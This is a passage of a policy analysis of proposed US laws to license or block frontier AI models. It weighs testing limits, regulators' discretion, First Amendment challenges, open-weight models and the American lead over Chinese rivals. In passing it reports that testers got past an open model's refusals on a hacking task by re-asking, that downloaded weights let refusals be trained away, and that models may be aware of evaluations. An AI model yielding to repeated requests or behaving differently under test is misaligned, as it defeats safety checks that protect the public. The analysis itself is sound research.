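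The FRONTIER Act weighs a model's benefits against its risks, which requires a probability of disaster that no test provides. Suppose a model will bring $10 billion in benefits, and the disaster would kill a million people. At $10 million a death, the loss would be $10 trillion, so the model passes if the chance of disaster is below one in a thousand. An auditor would struggle to tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand for an event that has never happened, but the model would fail at the first and pass at the second.

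Researchers can test the question in S. 5616 by giving one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, then comparing how well each group does at a task related to making a weapon. Developers already run trials like this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Dario Amodei mentioned "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they have to use a safer task and guess how well it predicts the dangerous one.

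Legislators can also mandate testing without setting a pass mark. S. 2938 does this by requiring participation in federal tests, and Sen. Blackburn's office describes a similar Energy Department programme in a broader AI bill. Such a law would let officials collect the evidence they need before setting a standard.

The objection also applies to a blocking power, though less strongly. Anthropic's plan, which Khan compares with the Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail, so somebody has to define failure. But the government would need to show only that a model can do something dangerous, and tests are much better at showing that than at showing a model is safe. Weak tests are therefore a stronger reason to reject a licence than to reject a blocking power. The drawback of a blocking power is that any danger the tests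 miss reaches the public.

### Starting with security and incident plans

Supporters of licensing can reply that an agency doesn't have to begin with the hardest question. Inspectors can already examine other RAAIA factors, including cybersecurity, protection against physical theft and plans for detecting incidents. CSIS found that safety frameworks, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation recur across state and foreign laws, so an agency could start from these shared requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, using practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

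An agency could test whether a company's plan works in practice by staging a harmless breach without warning and timing how long the company takes to notice. Anthropic's record suggests that this would be worthwhile. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. That incident dated from January, and Anthropic identified it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. A licence could require companies to run such searches routinely, and an inspector could check that they had done so.

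Security tests, like model tests, can reveal weaknesses but can't prove there are none. If hired experts fail to break into a data centre, someone else may still succeed. The Zero Energy network had passed a design review, and two models still got through it. A security standard may become inadequate within a year, so an agency would have to keep testing licensed companies with the best available models. Imperfect security is still worth having, since every obstacle makes theft slower and easier to spot.

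This reply therefore justifies licensing the company, much as the Blumenthal-Hawley framework proposed. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular model should go on sale, which the agency must still do even if the developer has excellent security and a well-rehearsed incident plan.

### Does uncertainty favour caution?

Some supporters would answer that if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the agency should refuse to license it, because a catastrophe may be irreversible and a delay is not. On this view, weak tests are an argument for licensing, because only a licence requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer.

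This works for a model that officials have a specific reason to fear, but it goes too far as a general rule. If approval requires proof that a model can't cause a catastrophe, and no test can provide that proof, the agency must refuse every frontier model until the science improves. That may be the right policy, but it is a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. An agency that is unwilling to impose a ban will approve models on evidence it knows to be weak, and the public may take the permit as a guarantee of safety.

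*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the choice of when to regulate as an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favour laws that produce evidence while companies continue to release models. The argument is good for risks that show up first as small incidents, as hacking did in 2026, but weaker for a risk whose first clear sign could be a catastrophe.

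As a compromise, a licensing agency could require stronger evidence for irreversible releases. This would reduce the harm from a badly set pass mark, though it wouldn't improve the pass mark itself.

### Why covering fewer models doesn't help

A narrow bill that exempts small developers and ordinary software leaves out the systems officials understand best. A fraud detector, for example, does one job, and banks have years of experience with how it fails. The bill covers the newest and most capable models, which are not yet in wide use. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that abilities could change suddenly with scale and that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes. Both possibilities matter most for these models.

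Narrow scope also gives an agency little to learn from. If it approved 28 flagship models a year and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the first catastrophe would take about 36 years, on average. The agency couldn't learn from experience whether its pass mark was ten times too lenient. Near misses would help only if officials knew which ones predict a catastrophe.

Five companies are few enough for skilled evaluators to study each one closely, which would be impossible under a broad law. Closer study improves the evidence, but METR's experience suggests that it won't produce a valid pass mark soon. RAIA's spending threshold therefore doesn't answer the objection, because it changes who needs a permit but not how anyone judges a model. RAAIA strengthens the objection in one respect, because it puts models in the permit tier partly because nobody fully understands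 the threat they pose, and then asks officials to score them.

Narrowing a bill by type of danger weakens this objection more than narrowing it by size does. S. 5616 covers a short list of risks, including hacking, which testers can assess fairly clearly, and biology, which they can assess more roughly. Loss of control, which testers find hardest to assess, isn't on the list, so the office would seldom have to test for it.

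## Do officials get too much discretion, and is approval a prior restraint?

When no test can settle whether a model is safe, officials have to rely on judgement, and RAAIA puts few limits on what they may consider. Critics object that officials could use this freedom to favour or punish particular companies, and that requiring permission before a release is censorship. The complaints are connected, because American courts are most hostile to a permit system when officials can refuse a permit for any reason.

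### How a company could follow every rule and still lose

RAAIA's agency would score each application and decide for itself how much each factor counts. One factor is the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans, and another is its demonstrated ability to forecast what its models can do. Suppose the agency gives those two factors 30 points out of 100, gives the written plans the other 70, and sets the pass mark at 75. A new company with perfect plans and no track record might get 70 points for its plans and 4 for the other two factors, and fail with 74. An established rival with mediocre plans could get 50 and 27, and pass with 77.

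It is reasonable for officials to consider a company's finances. A company that can't pay for guards won't protect its model weights, whatever it promises in its plan, and nuclear regulators also ask whether an applicant can afford to run a reactor. Reputation is harder to defend as a criterion, because an official can mark a company down for it without pointing to anything the company did.

The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes the worry less hypothetical. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the Pentagon's actions against the company violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), David Sacks denied that the later restrictions on Anthropic's models were related to the earlier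 disagreement and said they were only meant to keep people from a "cyber weapon". Because the criteria for federal review are unpublished, outsiders can't tell who is right. A reputation score would raise the same doubt about every close decision.

A bill can fix this by replacing reputation with facts an inspector can check, such as a company's earlier permit violations, incidents it failed to report, and money or insurance set aside for its plans. The bill should also require the agency to publish the weight of each factor and the pass mark before applications open, and to issue a permit to every applicant that passes.

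An obligation to issue the permit would strengthen a company's position in court as well. The Constitution guarantees fair procedures before officials withhold something the law entitles a company to, but offers much less protection when they may grant or refuse it as they choose. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study sympathetic to licensing, advise regulators to define what a lab is entitled to and from when. (MIRI, which supervised the study, calls it a starting point in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025).)

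### Chilson's case against the rule-making section

Neil Chilson mainly criticized section 6 of RAAIA, which covers how the agency makes rules. thezvi went through it paragraph by paragraph and conceded some of Chilson's criticism.

Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule normally waits 60 days before taking effect so that Congress has time to cancel it by joint resolution. RAAIA would let the agency's head skip the wait by declaring that the delay would leave a major security risk in place, though Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards. thezvi thought this reasonable, and it is less radical than Chilson's description suggests, because the Congressional Review Act already lets the president skip the wait in an emergency or for national security. RAAIA would give that decision to an agency head. thezvi also believed that courts could review the declaration, but the Congressional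 Review Act rules out court review of such decisions, so a company would probably have to challenge the rule itself.

Speed is the best argument for skipping the wait. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days for a proposed rule, typically up to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days for a review of the final text. With the 60-day wait, the process can total 300 days. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release four new flagship models in that time. However, existing law already lets agencies move faster by skipping public comment for "good cause". A federal appeals court accepted that reason for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' licences, issued more than a year after the September 11 attacks that prompted it.

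The 20% test is much harder to defend. After Congress cancels a rule, an agency can't reissue it in substantially the same form. Under RAAIA, a rule would count as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. Suppose Congress cancelled a rule that required permits above 10^25 FLOP. The agency could reissue it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25, which would raise the cost of the smallest covered training run from $14 million to about $17 million. It could also choose 8 × 10^24, which is stricter than the rule Congress rejected. If the agency's head then declared a security risk, the new rule would apply at once, and Congress would have to restart the cancellation process.

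thezvi called this "shenanigans" and wanted the test removed outright. As a replacement, thezvi suggested that agencies flag any rule resembling a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again or change its mind. (The test also appears to cite the wrong section of the Congressional Review Act, and a nearby clause refers to emergency powers in section 11, which deals with appeals.)

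Section 6 also limits the courts. If the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a judge could set the change aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Normally a judge can overturn a rule that ignores the evidence. But if officials misread a table and lowered RAAIA's benchmark trigger from 80% to 40%, a company could prove the mistake and still lose, because it would also have to prove that going back to 80% would pose no major security risk, which current tests can't establish.

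A commenter on the LessWrong copy of thezvi's review called the section a one-way ratchet, since the agency would have to make findings to relax a rule but not to tighten one. In the review, thezvi didn't love the limit on courts but thought its narrow wording and two exceptions made it reasonable. That seems too generous, because the clause protects rules made by mistake.

### Major questions and Loper Bright

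Chilson's objection is weakest against the clause on major questions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to regulate a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a matter, and conclude that no existing agency has the authority. RAAIA would give the new agency that authority, as the Court requires, by stating that Congress intends the agency to use every method in the Act. The clause goes too far only when it tells courts to interpret the whole Act broadly. thezvi disliked that language but doubted that Congress could keep up with AI if every decision needed a new law.

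Less than three months after the Center for AI Policy launched RAAIA, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, which ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If RAAIA's agency decided that a new chatbot button was a "feature" that needed a fresh training permit, a judge could disagree, and the ruling could undo years of agency guidance.

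Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion, but the agency must stay within the limits of that discretion and give sensible reasons for its choices. RAAIA expressly lets its agency make policy judgements about which safety measures are necessary, so judges would probably give it considerable room on those judgements. They would give some weight to the agency's interpretation of the statute's wording if that interpretation was thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. An agency that revises its criteria every year would struggle to show consistency.

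### A severability clause that asks judges to rewrite the law

Many statutes ask judges to keep the rest of the law if they strike down part of it. RAAIA's version warns that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It asks judges to keep the rest unless that would be counterproductive for security, and to amend an unconstitutional part if striking it would leave the law ineffective. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, read this as almost saying that AI is too scary for the Constitution to apply.

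thezvi had a similar first reaction but came round to the clause. An instruction to keep the remainder only where it helps is weaker than the usual one, and judges who repaired a provision would be respecting what Congress wanted. thezvi's example was the health-insurance mandate that the Supreme Court upheld as a tax in 2012. If the justices had decided that it wasn't a tax, such a clause would have let them turn it into one.

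thezvi liked this idea on condition that it was legal, and it probably isn't. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to rewrite a law on internet indecency to make it constitutional. Judges would most likely ignore RAAIA's request too, which makes the clause useless more than dangerous.

| RAAIA provision | Fault | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Reputation counts, and the agency chooses the weights | Use checkable facts, publish the weights first, and issue a permit to everyone who passes |
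| 60-day wait for new rules | Agency head can skip it, probably without court review | Leave the decision to the president, or let a court review it |
| 20% test | Agency can reissue a rule that Congress cancelled | Delete it |
| Major questions | Courts must interpret the whole Act broadly | Keep the grant of powers and delete that instruction |
| Court review | Stricter rules survive even when they rest on a mistake | Restore ordinary review, and let a judge keep a rule in force while the agency corrects it |
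| Severability | Judges must amend the law | Use a standard clause |

None of these cures depends on narrow scope. A law can score reputation or leave it out, whether it covers five labs or five thousand companies. Narrow scope may make favouritism easier, because officials who deal with only five applicants know each of them well and can choose a weight that hurts only one. Narrow scope therefore leaves the objection to discretion as strong as before, or somewhat stronger.

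RAIA's compulsory audit helps a little, because a company with a good audit would have independent evidence to show a judge if officials refused it a permit. But the Center for AI Policy's 2025 design still lets those officials demand more safeguards. A blocking power also involves discretion, since somebody has to decide which risks are unacceptable. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, complains that even the government's existing power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

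### When a permit system is a prior restraint

Will Duffield's charge of prior restraint draws on two lines of cases. The first concerns orders that block publication of particular material, which courts almost never allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A test from that case allows such an order only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

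Courts are more tolerant of permit systems, if the procedure protects applicants. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and required these safeguards:

- Officials must issue the permit or go to court within a short fixed period.
- The court must decide promptly.
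- The government must prove that it is entitled to suppress the film.

The Court later relaxed these rules for some permits. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the lead opinion didn't require the city to go to court when it refused a licence to an adult business, partly because officials weren't judging particular works. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for park events, the Court held that a permit system that ignores content doesn't need *Freedman*'s procedure, but does need standards that guide officials and let a judge review their decisions.

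RAAIA's scoring would cause the most trouble here. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down a rule that let a mayor set whatever terms he thought necessary and reasonable for newspaper racks on public property. An official who can lower an applicant's score because of its reputation has similar freedom.

### Is releasing a model speech?

These protections matter only if releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption program. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were a prior restraint on source code, and criticised the officials' unlimited discretion and the lack of firm deadlines. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court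 held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should also consider what the program does.

In the most important recent ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), an appeals court rejected a challenge to a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing firearms to people who aren't licensed manufacturers (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The court accepted that code can be protected speech, but it found that Defense Distributed hadn't offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026).

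The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is protected automatically or only if it shows further signs of expressiveness. If the justices decline the case, the ruling stands but doesn't become a national precedent (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

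An AI developer relying on the New Jersey ruling would have to explain what its model's weights express, and to whom. That would be difficult because nobody writes weights by hand and hardly anybody can interpret them, whereas people write source code for other people to read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes weights as mainly instructions for machines, and Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still considered the question open in October 2026.

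Developers have a better argument based on what models produce. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. The law professor Peter Salib replies that there is no protected speech without a protected speaker, though courts still apply a weaker form of review to rules on tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, which leaves the issue undecided. Dean Ball wants courts to protect frontier AI, but even he dismissed the slogan "code is speech" as "copium" in a 2026 post quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

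The strength of the prior restraint claim also depends on which permit a company needs. Buying chips communicates nothing, and neither does keeping weights on a private server. Training involves code that engineers wrote, but a training permit restricts only running the code, and they remain free to publish it. A deployment permit most resembles permission to publish, especially if the developer wants to release the weights. RAIA requires only a deployment permit, which is the hardest of these permits for a government lawyer to defend.

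### RAAIA's 60 days under Freedman

If a court did treat releasing a model as speech and saw the licence as a judgement about content, RAAIA would need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, and it doesn't have them.

RAAIA's deadline is too long and not firm enough. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. RAAIA's panel would have 60 days, and the draft allows for the possibility that it will miss that target. Judges might allow more time for testing a frontier model than for reviewing a film, but they probably wouldn't accept a wait with no fixed end.

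Court review would also come late. A refused company would have to go to the appeals board before suing, and thezvi's account of the bill mentions no deadline for the board or the court. If each took 60 days, the company would have waited 180 days in total. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days, so a developer could win its case long after the model was no longer worth releasing.

The burden of proof is the hardest fault to fix. RAAIA requires the developer to persuade the panel that its model is safe, while *Freedman* would require the government to prove that it may stop the release. If officials had to prove danger in court after every refusal, the licence would work much like a mandatory pause before release, combined with a power to block it.

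A drafter could still meet *Freedman* and keep the burden tolerable. For example, the agency could have 45 days to issue the permit or go to court, and the permit would issue automatically only if it did neither. If the agency went to court, a judge could have 30 days to decide while the model stayed off the market. Narrow scope helps because a court can't give prompt hearings to thousands of companies. With 28 flagship applications a year, an agency that refused a quarter of them would bring seven cases. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts require them.

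### If courts see a safety rule and not censorship

A court might instead decide that RAAIA regulates what models can do, regardless of any ideas they express. Judges would then apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about California's SB 1047, argues that safety laws would probably pass. Its two examples of what would fail are refusing every application without reading it and setting a standard that nobody can meet.

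A test could be lawful even if no current model passes it. Lawfare compares such a test to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. RAAIA's top tier would probably work as a ban at first, but it could be lawful by the same reasoning if officials based it on evidence of danger.

Mark and Scher are less confident about which test applies. An evaluator who checks whether a model gives instructions for a bioweapon is reading text, so a court might call the rule content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Lawfare has also published an argument that language models are close to pure speech and deserve that level of protection. A law can survive strict scrutiny, though it is difficult. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a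 ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

Under either test, a narrow scope helps if it limits the law to specific dangers. S. 5616 fits best, because officials could prohibit a model only after finding that it poses a risk on a short list and that the risk is insufficiently mitigated. RAIA is easier to attack because it selects developers by spending rather than danger. RAAIA would require permits for frontier models partly because nobody understands them yet, and its defenders would have to justify that reason.

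Covering very few companies also creates a legal risk. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on ink and paper partly because an exemption left only about a dozen publishers paying it. Later cases let a law single out a few speakers if something special about them justifies treating them differently. A threshold based on danger would probably qualify, but it is less certain that one based on spending would.

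Duffield's phrase "abjectly unconstitutional" is therefore too strong. thezvi complained that critics like Duffield raise false alarms, and wanted critics who would distinguish a hopeless bill from a flawed one. RAAIA looks flawed. Its deployment permit would probably fail if courts treated models as speech, and its reputation score would be a serious weakness even under the looser rules for park permits. Narrow scope weakens the constitutional objection where judges examine how well a law fits its purpose, but it doesn't fix missing deadlines or unlimited discretion.

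A blocking power might face a tougher test than a licence when officials use it. An order against one named model resembles the attempt to block publication of the Pentagon Papers more than it resembles a permit system, although every other developer stays free to release. ARI's proposal, which requires officials to go to a judge within 72 hours, comes much closer to the *Freedman* standard than the FRONTIER Act does. Disclosure laws avoid prior restraint but raise the question of whether the government can force a company to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case.

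## Does licensing ban open-weight models and help foreign rivals?

Developers that publish their models' weights have the best free-speech claim but would be the least likely to get a permit under RAAIA. Most leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which American agencies cannot easily block, so the complaint about open weights is tied to the complaint about foreign rivals.

### RAAIA's deployment criteria for a published model

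An American company might train a high-concern model and want to let anyone download it. Five of RAAIA's eight deployment considerations concern how the model would behave after release and whether the company could still control it.

The company must offer evidence that the model is robustly aligned under plausible conditions. Even if the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and somebody plausibly will. Attackers may not need to retrain the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

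The company also needs a plan for tracing how people use the model. It could ask for a name before each download, but it wouldn't know who received copies from the people who downloaded it. It also needs a plan for keeping the model out of places without adequate AI safety laws. The download terms could forbid use in those places, but the company couldn't enforce them.

Officials would then ask how the company will stop later changes, such as fine-tuning and plug-ins, from making the model more dangerous. People publish weights partly so that others can change them. Finally, the company must be able to monitor the model and shut it down, which it can't do when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

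thezvi gives an open-weight model zero on all five. The other three considerations are whether the model could speed up AI development, whether it could survive and spread on its own, and whether it could contribute directly to a catastrophe. If all eight counted equally, a perfect result on those three would earn 37.5 points out of 100. Officials could set the pass mark at 37, but a closed model could then pass with no monitoring, no tracing and no means of shutdown.

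The permit for holding weights is a further obstacle. One of its criteria is whether the company gives access only to people with the proper permits. Read literally, this means everyone who downloaded the model would need a permit.

### What the open-source clause changes

RAAIA requires officials reviewing open-weight models to fairly consider both the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development" and the risk that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model. They can't decide automatically and must go through all the criteria before refusing a license.

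thezvi thought the clause couldn't rescue a high-concern model, because any reasonable criteria would lead to the same refusal. At most, the developer might be able to share its source code or training data.

That seems right for a model with a dangerous capability, but it's less certain for one that is high-concern only because it is near the frontier. Such a model could do well on the three considerations about danger, and the clause would give a sympathetic panel a reason to approve it. Even if the panel refused, the company might be able to publish the weights later, once the model was no longer near the frontier.

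Neil Chilson complained in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the bill would make open-source projects track all their users and check that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe, defending the bill for the Center for AI Policy in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, called this false because the bill exempts open-source projects from application fees and requires regulators to treat open approaches fairly. Chilson's claim is too broad, since developers of low-concern systems have no duties. But Green-Lowe's answer doesn't remove the tracing requirement, and a free application does little for a developer who can't get the permit.

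### The case for open weights

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that open models increase competition by giving people free access to expensive technology. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, cited the history of open-source software in comments to the government (CDT, 2024). It pointed out that a web page probably comes from a server running Apache on Linux, and that 43% of websites use WordPress, all of which are open source. The comparison is fair for innovation but weaker for safety, because website owners want to install security updates, while a criminal won't install an update that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

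Open models also have advantages that a hosted service can't easily match. AISI notes that users can run them without sending data to the provider, that no provider can change or withdraw them, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* challenges RAAIA's criteria more directly. It argues that others besides the developer can reduce the risk, since companies that build applications can filter prompts, banks can block transactions, and fertiliser sellers and synthetic-biology firms can control dangerous supplies. RAAIA's deployment criteria, as thezvi lists them, mention none of these defences. A drafter could add them. They would help most against biological and chemical weapons, because an attacker has to buy materials, and less against hacking, which requires little more than a computer.

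Defenders can use open models against hackers too. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

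An experiment listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page supports Papadatos. The research group found that the newer GLM-5.3 could read Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users and turn them into working one-click attacks. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could use these attacks immediately, while users were still waiting for the update.

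### Which open models the bills would leave alone

Most open-weight developers would never need to apply for a permit. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models from 2025 and early 2026, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the prices used earlier, that much computing would cost $6 million to $8 million.

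The 10^26 threshold in S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act is about 20 times higher, so the objection does not apply to them for models of that size. It does not apply to RAIA for small labs, but RAIA might still cover a small open model from OpenAI or Google if the bill's $1 billion exemption refers to a developer's total spending.

RAAIA weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it. Models of this size start in the medium-concern tier, where developers have duties but don't need a deployment permit before publishing the weights. A dangerous capability would move a model to the permit tier, and after the Firefox experiment officials could reasonably put GLM-5.3 there.

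The objection still applies to models in RAAIA's permit tier, despite the bill's narrow scope. It probably applies to RAIA too, because auditors have to certify safeguards that anyone who downloads the model could remove. S. 5616 is more favourable to open models, because the danger an American open model adds would be judged against a baseline that includes free Chinese models below the bill's threshold.

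The immediate loss to American developers would be small, since few of them publish their best weights. According to Epoch AI, even Meta made its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, available only through an interface to its own computers. But developers would lose the option of publishing their best weights later.

Under the FRONTIER Act's blocking power, a developer could publish open weights without approval, but an emergency order couldn't recall the copies. A worried official would have to act before publication, on less evidence than with a closed model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A permit could apply this by allowing a developer to give the weights to vetted researchers first, and to everyone later if the tests went well.

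### How large the American lead is

Altman's argument about foreign competition depends partly on how far ahead American developers are. Researchers usually measure the gap by taking a new Chinese or open model, finding the earliest American or closed model that performed as well, and counting the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so its results may slightly overstate the gap.

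CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That comparison doesn't show whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind closed ones in general ability between January and May 2026, slightly further behind than in October 2025. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private tests. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately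 or not, so the private tests are probably better evidence.

These figures are for open models from any country. For Chinese models, open or closed, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

Headlines often give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These percentages of a test score show that the gap is closing, but not how much of the US lead a 60-day wait would use up.

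### What 60 and 240 days would cost

RAAIA's target is 60 days for one permit, or 240 days for four in sequence. The table shows how many months of the American lead in public models would remain if every American release were delayed by that much and foreign releases weren't.

| Measurement | Lead now | After 60 days | After 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, open models | 4–7 | 2–5 | None |
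| Epoch AI, hacking, open models | 6–7 | 4–5 | None |
| Epoch AI, general ability, open models | 4 | 2 | None |
| yaroslavvb, general ability, open models | 3.4 | 1.4 | None |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 | 6–8 | 0–2 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average | 5 on average | None on average |

A 60-day delay would therefore use up between a fifth and three-fifths of the lead, and a 240-day delay would use up nearly all of it on almost any measure. Zuckerberg's warning that a month's delay could lose America its lead looks exaggerated, though a month matters when the lead may be only four months.

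The four-month estimate of the gap is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its capabilities index and says the frontier gains 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. On this scale, 60 days is equivalent to 2.3 points and 240 days to 9.2.

While a finished model waits for a deployment permit, the company loses sales and foreign customers, but its engineers can start on the next model, perhaps using the finished one to help. The wait shortens the lead in public products once, by 60 days, and may not shorten the lead in technology at all.

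Delays to training can add up. Suppose a lab needs a year for each major advance and has to wait 60 days before starting the next. A year's progress then takes 425 days, and the lab's pace falls from 14 points a year to about 12. A rival that kept gaining 14 would close an 8-point gap in about four years. RAIA avoids these delays because it seems to require a permit only for deployment. RAAIA would cause them only if companies couldn't get training permits while other work continued. SAFE's limits on capability growth would slow research directly, which is their purpose.

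Delaying a model's release might slow foreign developers too. If Chinese labs train their models partly on the answers of American ones, they can't start copying a model until it is public. How much of their progress depends on this is uncertain.

Altman's argument also holds only if rivals won't wait. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Chinese labs were moving ahead while some American ones slowed their releases over security risks. But it also reported that Z.ai was giving its GLM-5.3 model only to selected security partners. According to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights to finish safety work. By mid-October Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as open-weight, so the delay, which involved no American permit, probably lasted about two months or less.

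Price may matter more to foreign customers than a two-month wait. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model didn't get as far in the test, but a customer who is satisfied with it probably won't switch to an American model just because that model arrived sooner.

### What a US permit can do about a foreign model

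As written, some of the bills apply to foreign developers. S. 5616 covers a model if people in the United States have access to it. The House text of the FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available in "interstate or foreign commerce", including for modification or copying, so it would cover a Chinese company that put weights online for Americans to download.

Both cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though. If GLM-5.3 took about as many as the 4.4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI estimates for the earlier GLM-4.7, neither would cover it. Chinese firms tend to spend less on computing, so a high compute threshold could make American companies wait while exempting foreign models that perform nearly as well. A narrow scope strengthens the objection here. A capability test would treat both countries' models alike, but officials would still have to enforce the result.

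Enforcement is easiest when a foreign company sells Americans access to a model on its own servers. The government could fine the company, block its payments or threaten its American business. If an American cloud company hosts the foreign model, officials can order the host to stop.

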